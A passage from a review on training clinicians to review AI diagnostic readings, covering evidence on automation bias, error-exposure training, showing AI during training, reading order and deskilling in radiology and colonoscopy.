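Evidence from autism diagnosis points in the same direction, but there is much less of it. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians and trainees to decide from written records whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. For half the cases, software highlighted relevant sentences and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who had completed their medical training made four correct decisions out of six, while those still in training made none out of four.

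These ten decisions concerned only two children, and the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in one child's record that revealed the diagnosis. As in the breast study, the researchers did not assign participants' level of training at random. People who have finished their training differ from trainees in many ways, including age and authority.

In *Expertise modulates automation bias and sentinel behavior in human-AI collaborative diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), fourteen readers checked real X-rays of newborns for air that had leaked into the abdomen, which is a surgical emergency. When a fairly reliable AI model was wrong, radiology residents accepted its reading 52% of the time, neonatologists 33% and paediatric radiologists 20%.

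Yet the residents and neonatologists were almost equally accurate unaided (86% and 85%), and the radiologists were only slightly better (90%). Reading skill therefore doesn't seem to fully explain why some groups deferred to the AI more than others. But these acceptance rates appear to come from only five X-rays, and there were only three neonatologists.

Inexperienced readers don't always over-rely heavily on AI. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, reports that wrong AI feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points, compared with 4.8 points for all participants. But in *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), three junior radiologists followed wrong AI readings in only about 10% of cases.

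The Swedish eardrum study by Hedman and colleagues is evidence against the idea that skill weakens deference. They also recorded unaided answers from the same people on the same photographs, which allows a rough check of the worked example's assumption. The table converts each group's fall in accuracy into standard deviations, again treating accuracy as a hit rate.

| Clinical experience | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with the wrong AI reading | Shift |
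|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 0.57 |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 0.45 |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 0.41 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 0.51 |

The most experienced doctors were much better at the diagnosis, but the wrong AI readings shifted their answers about as much as the students'. The worked example assumes this pattern. The calculation is crude because there were only three misleading photographs, with three possible answers to each, but it is at least as relevant to perceptual training as the residents' responses to written cases.

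All of these studies use experience or completed training as a proxy for perceptual training. Years of clinical work also teach people how diseases develop and how to disagree with a colleague, which a few hundred images with feedback are unlikely to do. So even if experienced clinicians do defer less to AI, perceptual training may not have the same effect.

### Practice with the system's mistakes

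Error-exposure training is meant to change what people expect of the software, whether or not it improves their perception. The most informative experiments come from process control, where operators supervise largely automatic machinery.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, identified the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by opening displays of tank levels and gas flows.

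The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed during training, raising no alarm for two of the ten faults. The experimenter gave these students feedback on the faults they had detected. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly throughout training.

In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had received only the warning, 80% failed to notice it in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. The groups were small, so these percentages probably represent eight people out of ten and two out of eleven. The students who had experienced failures had also checked the system more often when there was no alarm, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

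The aid missed another fault soon afterwards, and the groups hardly differed (22% and 18%). The other students had apparently learned as much from a single failure during the test as they would have from the training. In the simulation, people can see the consequences of a missed fault within minutes, but a radiologist who misses a cancer the AI didn't mark may not find out for years, so training may be the only chance to learn this lesson quickly.

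The training did not reduce commission errors. When the aid named the wrong fault at the end of the test, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. The students had learned to look for faults when there was no alarm, but they had not learned to doubt the aid's diagnosis.

In a companion experiment, participants encountered false diagnoses during training rather than missed faults. According to Bahner and colleagues, they later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had received only a warning, but did not check the system more when the aid raised no alarm.

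If the same is true of AI readings, practice with false marks will make reviewers inspect marks more carefully but won't make them search unmarked tissue. A training programme would therefore need to include both false marks and misses. Experienced mammogram readers may need to spend more of the time on missed cancers, since those in the British eye-tracking study already handled false marks fairly well.

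### Whether the lesson lasts

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a similar simulation to compare the effects of good and bad experiences with the aid. For half of their 88 engineering students, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault. It then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already reported the same experiment in *Misuse of automation*, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

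At the end, nine of the 44 students who had not experienced an earlier failure (20%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (5%). The early failure also lowered students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even as their trust returned, these students kept checking 97% of the information they needed, compared with 92% in the other group. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust.

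The errors themselves are less reassuring:

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Accepted it, no earlier failure | Accepted it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

After 20 correct diagnoses, students with and without an earlier failure made almost the same number of errors. The numbers are too small to show whether the benefit had faded or lasted. A clinician who uses good software may see hundreds of correct AI readings between errors, over months rather than hours.

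More checking does not always prevent errors. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the displays they needed to reject it, but four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had just seen. In another experiment in the same paper, 11 of the 18 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had checked everything. Students who caught the error had spent longer on the contradictory displays, while those who missed it had not.

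A reviewer may recognise a faint cancer in a practice session and still miss it at work, because she looks at it without much attention after the software has cleared the image. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It is a particular worry for perceptual training because her d′ in practice would then overstate her sensitivity when an AI reading is on the screen.

These experiments seem to contradict a prominent review. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts, that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

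The experiments support the claim that training cannot prevent over-reliance if "prevented" means eliminated, since 18% of the students who had experienced missed faults in training still overlooked the first one in the test. But the fall from 20% to 5% is hard to reconcile with a claim that training makes no difference. Manzey himself and his colleagues suggested in 2012 that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure. A warning is not enough, because the students who made most of the errors had received one.

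In the simulation, a student who opened the right displays and paid attention had clear evidence that the aid was wrong, but a reviewer can study a mammogram carefully and still not know whether the AI is wrong. Error-exposure training may therefore make reviewers check more often without making their checks more accurate. This is a good reason to combine it with perceptual training, though nobody seems to have tested the combination.

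The newborn X-ray study hints that frequent errors make clinicians more alert. The clinicians in the study also used a second AI model, which the researchers had trained to make mistakes. Residents accepted 18% of this model's wrong readings, compared with 52% of the reliable model's. But the two models' errors were on different X-rays, and the second model's may have been easier to spot. The specialists accepted none of the second model's false "normal" readings, while the residents accepted five out of 30.

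Lee, Kim and colleagues also describe a free web tool that lets clinicians practise with both reliable and error-prone AI, but they report no results showing that it works. The review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* recommends a similar exercise in which residents and teachers discuss cases where the AI disagreed with an expert, then record their reasons for accepting or overriding it. Both proposals are sensible, but the best evidence for them still comes from research with engineering students and a simulated spacecraft.

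### Courses about AI

A general course about AI is easier to organise than practice with hundreds of images, but physicians who take one can still be misled by wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically.

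The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them got recommendations without errors. The other half got recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73% for those given a set in which three of the six recommendations were flawed. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20), averaged over all six cases. If all of the harm came from the three flawed recommendations, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. But some of the harm could have come from the other three cases, if physicians who noticed an error then rejected good advice.

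The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced over-reliance. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points too, or as many as 25. The trial shows only that a substantial problem remained after 20 hours of instruction. Measuring the course's effect would require randomly assigning physicians to take it or not.

An exercise for medical students has the same limitation. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26.

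Students whose accuracy rose or fell reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They evidently noticed that the AI had changed their minds, but their ratings didn't show whether its influence had helped or hurt. Hayden and colleagues describe no group that used the chatbot without the lecture, so it is unclear whether the lecture kept any student from following bad advice. The students who did worst at first gained the most, partly because they had the most room to improve.

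### Training that goes too far

A reviewer who ignores the software avoids its wrong readings but also loses its help. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two causes of under-reliance that training could easily create. People may distrust a system because of its past errors, or they may overestimate their own ability. Error-exposure training risks causing distrust, and perceptual training risks causing overconfidence if the practice images are easier than the ones people see at work.

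In the worked example, the reader who learned to defer less found 66% of the cancers that the software missed, while the reader who learned to see better found 60%. But the first reader also recalled 11% of the healthy women whom the software had correctly cleared, compared with 3% for the second.

This difference matters a lot in screening. In the earlier example with 2,000 women, the software left 1,792 examinations unflagged, and one of those women had cancer. At the example's rates, the reader who sees better would recall about 52 of the 1,791 healthy women in this group, and the reader who defers less would recall about 195. The 143 extra recalls would only slightly raise the chance of finding the one cancer.

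The number of errors in the training set probably affects how sceptical people become. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people diagram tasks and a generative AI system with an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used the system less. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

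A training set in which half of the AI readings are wrong may teach reviewers to expect the AI to be wrong half the time. Similarly, in perceptual training, students who saw a higher proportion of cancer cases became more willing to call images abnormal. Trainers need to include enough errors for reviewers to learn from, but they may then need to show a long run of mostly correct AI readings.

Ideally, people would learn to doubt the AI only when it is wrong. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) looked for this selective doubt in 116 French pupils in grades 8 and 9. Some classes attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days later, all the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot and could use a suggested prompt or write their own. Half of the suggested prompts left out important information.

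| Pupils | Accepted a good prompt | Accepted a poor prompt | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the workshop | 79% | 67% | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| With the workshop | 74% | 52% | 0.6 | −0.3 |

Pupils who attended the workshop accepted significantly fewer poor prompts. They also accepted slightly fewer good prompts, but that drop could easily be due to chance. This pattern suggests that they mainly grew more doubtful of poor prompts, though the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. The d′ and c values, calculated from the group averages with acceptance of a good prompt as a hit, suggest that the pupils became a little more discerning and more sceptical in general. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the classes may have differed before the workshop. The results may also not apply to clinicians, because choosing a prompt is very different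 from checking a scan.

Teaching people about an AI system's particular weaknesses can backfire, just as general warnings can. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), people who learned where a language model tends to fail became better at anticipating its errors on questions from ten academic subjects and worse on questions from four. Similarly, a reviewer who learns that the software often misses faint distortions might become too relaxed about calcifications.

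There is little evidence that training makes clinicians rely on AI too little. In the autism study, participants who had completed their medical training decided correctly in nine of 16 cases when the software's suggestion was right, and in 15 of 22 cases without the software. Leroy and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been too sceptical. But they made only about two fewer correct decisions than they would have at their unaided rate, a difference that could easily be chance.

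Reviewers in routine practice also start with very different levels of trust in the software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used software to detect blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all.

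The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists had learned to trust good software or that they had stopped checking it, and agreement rates can't show which. Some overrides appear to have been mistaken. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged, both the radiologist and the software found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Clots can dissolve with treatment, so some of those diagnoses may have been correct.

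A course that teaches reviewers to doubt the AI could help a radiologist who accepts nearly all of its findings but harm one who already rejects half of them. Trainers should therefore measure how each reviewer responds to right and wrong AI readings before deciding what to teach.

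## Whether to show the AI to learners during training

Although reviewers work with an AI reading on the screen, a trainer can have them practise without it, show it to them from the start, or reveal it only after they have committed to their own answer.

Practising without AI, as people did in most of the perceptual training experiments, builds the skill that a reviewer needs when the software is wrong, but it gives learners no experience of weighing an AI reading against what they see. Showing the AI from the start is closer to the real job, and accurate software can draw attention to features that a beginner would overlook. However, learners may rely on the software instead of examining the image, or pick up its mistakes. Asking learners for their own answer before showing them the AI's makes them examine the image themselves and leaves a record of what they thought. It also takes longer,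 and people who have committed to an answer may stick with it when the AI is right.

*AI as Teammate* (2026) distinguishes never-skilling (people never learn to do a task without AI), mis-skilling (they learn to do it wrongly) and deskilling (they lose an ability they once had). Never-skilling can be harmless. For example, surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became common may never have learned to operate without it, and they don't need to. But clinicians who review AI readings do need to be able to read cases without AI.

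None of the experiments below compared all three arrangements, so the choice between them rests partly on inference.

### Learning to read lung scans with AI

*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question. The participants were master's students in medical sciences at a Chinese teaching hospital who had no experience diagnosing from scans. *Tool and Trainer?*, mentioned earlier, is probably an earlier version of the same work.

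In the first experiment, 336 students attended a one-hour lecture, then a 25-minute workshop in which an instructor went through ten real cases. Half of the students saw the output of a commercial AI system in their teaching material, which included a green outline around the lung nodule, measurements such as its volume, and an estimated probability of cancer.

The students then judged whether the nodules on 30 CT scans were cancerous, and half of each workshop group saw the AI output for these scans too. He and colleagues call this stage "practice", but it worked as a test, and they describe no feedback on the answers. Pathology had confirmed that 15 of the nodules were cancers, and the other 15 had not changed significantly in three years.

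| AI in the workshop | AI during the 30 scans | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% | 65% | 79% | 57% | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| No | Yes | 75% | 80% | 70% | 80% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | 71% | 70% | 74% | 68% | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Yes | Yes | 81% | 81% | 84% | 78% | 1.8 | −0.1 |

Precision is the share of cancer diagnoses that were correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity. All the figures except accuracy are rough calculations from the group averages and the reported differences between groups.

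Students who saw the AI only during the 30 scans raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers than students who never saw it. Their precision was 15 percentage points higher and their recall nine points lower. For students who saw the AI only in the workshop, precision was five points higher and recall five points lower. Only students who had the AI at both stages did better on both measures, with precision 16 points higher and recall five points higher. Both five-point differences in recall were of borderline statistical significance.

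The third row is the most relevant to perceptual training, because those students learned with the AI and then worked without it. They were three points more accurate than students who never saw the AI. Their d′ rose by only about 0.1, while their c rose by about 0.2, so the workshop seems to have made them more cautious about diagnosing cancer as well as slightly better at recognising it.

He and colleagues estimate that experienced radiologists get 78% to 93% of comparable scans right, so the best group of students scored at the bottom of the experts' range. But the AI system alone got 25 of the 30 scans right, or 83%, so even the best group would have scored slightly higher by copying its answers.

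### The five scans that the AI got wrong

The result closest to the reviewer's task concerns the five scans that the AI misread. Students who saw the AI during the test disagreed with these wrong readings 67% of the time if their workshop had not included AI and 65% if it had, so both groups accepted about a third of them.

Students whose workshop had included AI rejected 16% of the AI's correct readings, compared with 23% for students whose workshop had not. AI-assisted training therefore reduced under-reliance, but it left over-reliance almost unchanged.

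The two-point difference on wrong readings could easily be due to chance (p = 0.72). The 95% confidence interval runs from five points in one direction to eight in the other, so AI-assisted training could have made over-reliance somewhat worse or slightly better. The interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis treats 840 judgements as independent when they came from 168 students looking at the same five scans.

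Students disagreed with two-thirds of the AI's wrong readings, but they did not necessarily notice that many mistakes. There were only two possible answers, so a student who ignored the AI would disagree with a wrong reading whenever their own answer was right. Students who never saw the AI were right about 68% of all 30 scans. We would need their accuracy on the five scans the AI misread to find out how many correct judgements the AI overturned.

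### Fifteen scans with AI, then fifteen without

The second experiment tested more directly whether people learn from using AI. He and colleagues randomly assigned another 240 students to three groups. The first group never saw the AI. The second saw a reduced version in the workshop that showed only the outline and the probability of cancer. The third had an ordinary workshop but saw the full AI output for the first 15 of the 30 test scans.

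On the last 15 scans, which everyone read unaided, accuracy was 78% for students who had never seen the AI, 82% for those who had seen it in the workshop, and 88% for those who had just used it. Compared with students who had never seen the AI, those who had just used it had precision seven points higher and recall ten points higher, and a change of threshold alone would not raise both.

These students had apparently learned a lot from 15 scans, probably because an AI that is usually right can stand in for feedback. A student who thinks a nodule is harmless, then sees a 90% probability of cancer beside it, has a reason to look again at its edges. The students who worked alone had no comparable feedback.

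For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that AI is better than perceptual training with verified answers. A fair comparison would need a group that read the first 15 scans alone and then saw the pathology results. The test also came immediately after training, so nobody knows how long the gain lasted.

### Second opinions

Training can also affect whether colleagues make the same mistakes. At the hospital where He and colleagues worked, doctors often seek a second opinion on a suspicious scan, and a third if the first two disagree. These extra opinions help much less if everyone misses the same cancers.

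He and colleagues simulated the process by drawing three students at random from the same group and taking the majority's answer. They compared the result with the accuracy expected from three people of the same ability whose errors were independent. For example, if three readers are each right 68% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 76% of the time.

| AI in the first experiment | One student | Majority of three | Majority if errors were independent |
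|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 70% | 76% |
| During the 30 scans only | 75% | 83% | 85% |
| In the workshop only | 71% | 73% | 80% |
| Both | 81% | 89% | 91% |

Extra opinions added eight points for students who had the AI in front of them, but just two points for students who had seen it only in the workshop and for those who had never seen it. In the second experiment, students who had used the AI for the first 15 scans still shared fewer errors when they worked without it.

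This result may seem surprising, since people who look at the same AI reading could all repeat its mistakes. He and colleagues suggest that using AI helps people refine their individual rules. A simpler explanation is that the AI corrected errors that most students would have made without it on certain difficult scans, while its own errors misled only about a third of the students. A second opinion from another user would be much less useful if the software misled most of its users.

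The comparison with independent errors also overstates how much training makes people think alike, because even readers who have learned in completely different ways will tend to misread the same hard scans.

### Learning the software's mistakes

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, found that students can adopt an AI system's errors and keep making them after the AI is removed. The researchers showed 86 medical students simulated tissue samples, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. The students had to diagnose an invented disease by judging which colour was more common.

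After a short training round, half of the students classified 60 samples, each shown from the start with a simulated AI's label of "positive" or "negative". The label was right for 50 samples and wrong for the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light. The other students classified the same kinds of sample without the AI, and nobody received feedback. Both groups then classified 25 more samples without AI.

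| Samples | Stage | Errors, students who had AI | Errors, students who worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The type the AI always got wrong | First 60 samples | 35% | 1% |
| The same type | After the AI was gone | 26% | 1% |
| All other types with a right answer | After the AI was gone | 0% | 2% |

Some samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. Students who had used the AI also gave its mistaken label to 76% of these samples, compared with 39% for the other students. Students who made more errors tended to rate the AI as more helpful and more accurate.

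This simulated AI left students worse at part of the task, while the lung-scan system seems to have left them better overall, although both were right 83% of the time. The pattern of errors could explain much of the difference. The simulated AI made the same mistake on every sample of one type, which amounts to teaching a false rule. The lung-scan system made five errors on real patients' scans, and students may have found no rule in them.

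The students also differed greatly in how much they could learn from the AI. Those who classified tissue without the AI made almost no errors, so there was little to learn from it except its mistake. Students who read lung scans without the AI were wrong in about a quarter to a third of cases.

A third explanation is that the two teams measured different things. He et al. averaged accuracy over many scans. A student's average could have risen even if the student picked up a wrong idea about one kind of nodule. When the results of Vicente et al. are averaged over all the unaided samples that had a right answer, the measured harm falls from 25 points to about five.

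Feedback and AI-assisted teaching explain the contrast less well, because the most successful students in the second lung experiment had received neither before they began using the AI.

Diagnostic software probably falls between these two systems. Its errors are less uniform than those of the simulated AI, but they can cluster, for instance on faint distortions or on scans of patients who moved. Trainees who use it without seeing verified diagnoses could learn to dismiss the findings they will later need to catch.

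Feedback should help in principle, and there has been one attempt to test this. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cabitza and Vicente gave 289 medical students AI advice alone, advice with information about the AI's confidence, or feedback after each case on whether they and the AI had been right. Cabitza and Vicente concluded that what the students learned depended on which of these they received. However, "positive" was the right answer to all the later unaided cases that depended on a hidden diagnostic cue, so students could have done well on these cases just by becoming more willing to say "positive".

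### Residents who learn breast imaging

Evidence from qualified doctors in training is more limited. Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *The application of computer-aided diagnosis in Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System*, randomly divided 12 residents into three groups to learn to classify breast ultrasound images by BI-RADS category. All attended a day of teaching, took a test, and then spent 20 hours over the next month studying 100 cases with their pathology results. One group used experts' written descriptions of the cases, and the second used an AI system's descriptions. The third had about three hours of face-to-face teaching from experts and studied alone for the rest of the time.

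| Method | First test (out of 100) | Second test (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-study | 30 | 38 |
| Study with AI | 28 | 52 |
| Expert teaching | 32 | 54 |

The AI group did nearly as well as the group taught by experts, which is encouraging for hospitals where experts have little time to teach. But each group had only four residents, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the experts' category. The AI usually agreed with those experts, so residents who had learned to imitate it would also score well. The test didn't measure whether residents could recognise the AI's mistakes.

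Other studies of teaching with AI have had mixed results. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* summarises a multicentre trial in which, over 18 months, AI-assisted and specialist training both improved residents' diagnosis of thyroid nodules more than conventional training did. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, students who trained with AI became no more accurate at finding tooth decay than those who trained conventionally, but they didn't get worse at reading X-rays when the AI was removed. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a scoping review, contrasts AI-assisted training on 100 hip X-rays, which helped students, with training on 15 chest X-rays, which didn't. The chest software was also less accurate, so the number of cases may not be the only reason for the difference.

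*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) studied what residents do when they see an AI reading after giving their own answer. Ten residents with 3 to 12 months of breast imaging experience graded 223 breasts unaided. Four weeks later they saw the same images again, with their original grades and the AI reading, and could revise their answers.

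The residents changed the grade in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%). Of these changes, 131 moved the grade closer to the one that two experts had agreed on, and 80 moved it further away. The residents also flagged 82% of the breasts that the experts found suspicious, instead of 72%, without flagging more of the rest.

The residents' confidence changed more often than their grades, rising in 372 readings and falling in 57. In 325 readings they changed only their confidence, and for 83% of these they said they trusted the AI over their initial judgement. Agreement with the software evidently reassured them, which is dangerous when both have missed the same cancer. Trainers should therefore not treat growing confidence as a sign of growing skill.

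No residents reread the images unaided, so some of these changes might have happened even without AI. The experts' grades are also an imperfect standard, since Cîrlig and colleagues did not check them against pathology.

### Whether unaided skill fades

People who already have the skill could lose it by working with AI every day. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and the software marks possible polyps on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

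Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% (226 of 795) of the colonoscopies before and 22.4% (145 of 648) after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres.

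However, the doctors' workload and patients changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argued that fatigue or lack of time could explain the lower detection rate. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months.

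The patients in the second period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more, so these changes would have opposite effects on detection. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both and still found lower odds of detection after the introduction of AI. But their adjustment was incomplete, because they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that they also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

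The colonoscopies with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. The drop could be chance, or the AI may have only partly made up for a loss of skill. But the rate would also fall if the new patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were busier.

In his literature search, Sánchez found no other direct evidence of lost unaided skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

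| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, there was no evidence that they kept this gain. The experienced doctors neither gained nor lost much. The trial may have missed modest effects because some of the inexperienced doctors did only a few colonoscopies in the last phase.

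The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear after the AI is withdrawn. If so, the Polish doctors may have still been able to recognise an adenoma but searched less carefully out of habit.

Either problem would matter when reviewing AI readings, because a missed cancer harms the patient whether the reviewer couldn't recognise it or didn't look for it. But neither study measured how often doctors caught the software's errors. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) similarly notes that none of the experiments it reviews can replace a delayed test of people's ability to check an AI system's work.

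### What a trainer can do now

In the most defensible routine, learners answer first, then see the AI reading and can revise their answer, and finally see the verified diagnosis. This keeps the main benefit of practising alone and gives them experience with the software. The verified diagnosis matters most when the learner and the AI agree on a wrong answer, because nothing else would alert the learner to the mistake.

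Some evidence from outside medicine supports having learners answer before they see the AI's answer. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked a simulated AI assistant for help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone. Their later skill was more closely related to how much they had reasoned for themselves than to how often they had asked for help. This is only a correlation, and people who found the puzzles hard may have both asked more and learned less.

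Complete beginners probably need some practice without AI before they start this routine, because otherwise they would be comparing the AI's readings with guesses. In a first session of 40 mammograms, for example, they could read 20 with feedback but no AI, then 20 with the AI revealed after their answer. A department without verified diagnoses for its cases should be wary of using the software's readings as an answer key. Those readings may raise average accuracy, as they seem to have done for the students who read lung scans, but learners could also pick up the software's regular mistakes.

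Experienced staff who use AI every day could read a small set of images without it each month. The evidence that they will otherwise lose skill is weak, but the sessions take little time and would reveal any decline.

The trainer should also find out which types of lesion the local software tends to miss, and score learners separately on those types when they read unaided. If a learner's overall accuracy rises but they find fewer of these lesions, they may be copying the software and should practise on that type again without it.

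## Changes to display and reading order that can accompany training

A department can have reviewers answer before they see the AI reading in everyday work as well as in teaching. It can also change how the AI reading looks, or what happens to it afterwards. These changes take money and reviewers' time that could otherwise go to training. For a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, ten extra seconds on each would add up to about 14 hours a year, enough time to complete nine of the Australian BREAST test sets.

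### An unaided reading before the AI reading

Reviewers who answer before seeing the AI's reading search the image without the influence of an outline or score, and they can then compare their answer with the AI's. In an opinion piece for AuntMinnieEurope, Filippo Pesapane says that, of the available protections against anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, this takes the fewest resources.

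His own experiment gives the advice little support. Pesapane and colleagues published it in *European Radiology* in 2026, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the results. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS.

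In the second session, the radiologists saw the AI reading before giving their own answer for some cases and after it for others. When they saw it before answering, they followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they saw it afterward, they changed a correct first answer to match the altered advice in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

The first percentage includes mistakes that the radiologists would have made without AI. The second excludes them, but its denominator includes readings in which the first answer was already wrong, leaving no correct answer to overturn. The radiologists' unaided answers were right in 86% of the cases with unaltered advice. If their unaided answers were as accurate in the cases with altered advice, they abandoned about 39% of their correct first answers.

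Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found a clearer effect of reading order. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists which of 33 findings appeared in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw a real AI system's output from the start, and the others saw it only after entering provisional answers. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed a provisional answer that differed from the AI's.

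Answering first therefore reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. This AI system was more accurate than the radiologists, and those who saw its output from the start did slightly better overall. Answering first would compare more favorably with software that is less accurate than the clinicians who review its output.

It is unclear why Pesapane's radiologists abandoned so many correct answers while the veterinary radiologists kept theirs. One possible reason is that moving a mammogram by one category feels like a small concession, whereas the veterinary radiologists had to declare a finding present or absent. But the Swedish doctors and students who assessed eardrums had to change the whole diagnosis, and they still overturned 54% of their correct answers when the AI reading was wrong.

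Experiments with laypeople have also had conflicting results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong advice if they answered before seeing it, and an earlier one of their own in which the order made no detectable difference.

The effect on reading time is also uncertain. The veterinary radiologists took about as long with either order, but Michael Bernstein, who studies radiologists' use of AI at Brown University, told AJMC (2026) that interpreting images twice will increase reading time. Fogliato and colleagues also found that radiologists who had answered first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, even though disagreement is a good reason to ask for one.

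### Heatmaps and other explanations

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's output. If the software flags a mammogram as suspicious and the brightest patch lies over a harmless skin fold, the reviewer has a reason to reject the finding. A heatmap is probably less useful when the software has missed a cancer, because it may not highlight the right spot.

In the third session of Pesapane's experiment, which used heatmaps, the radiologists made the same kinds of error in 32 of 180 readings when the AI came first and 31 of 180 when it came second. The total for both orders halved, from 126 to 63.

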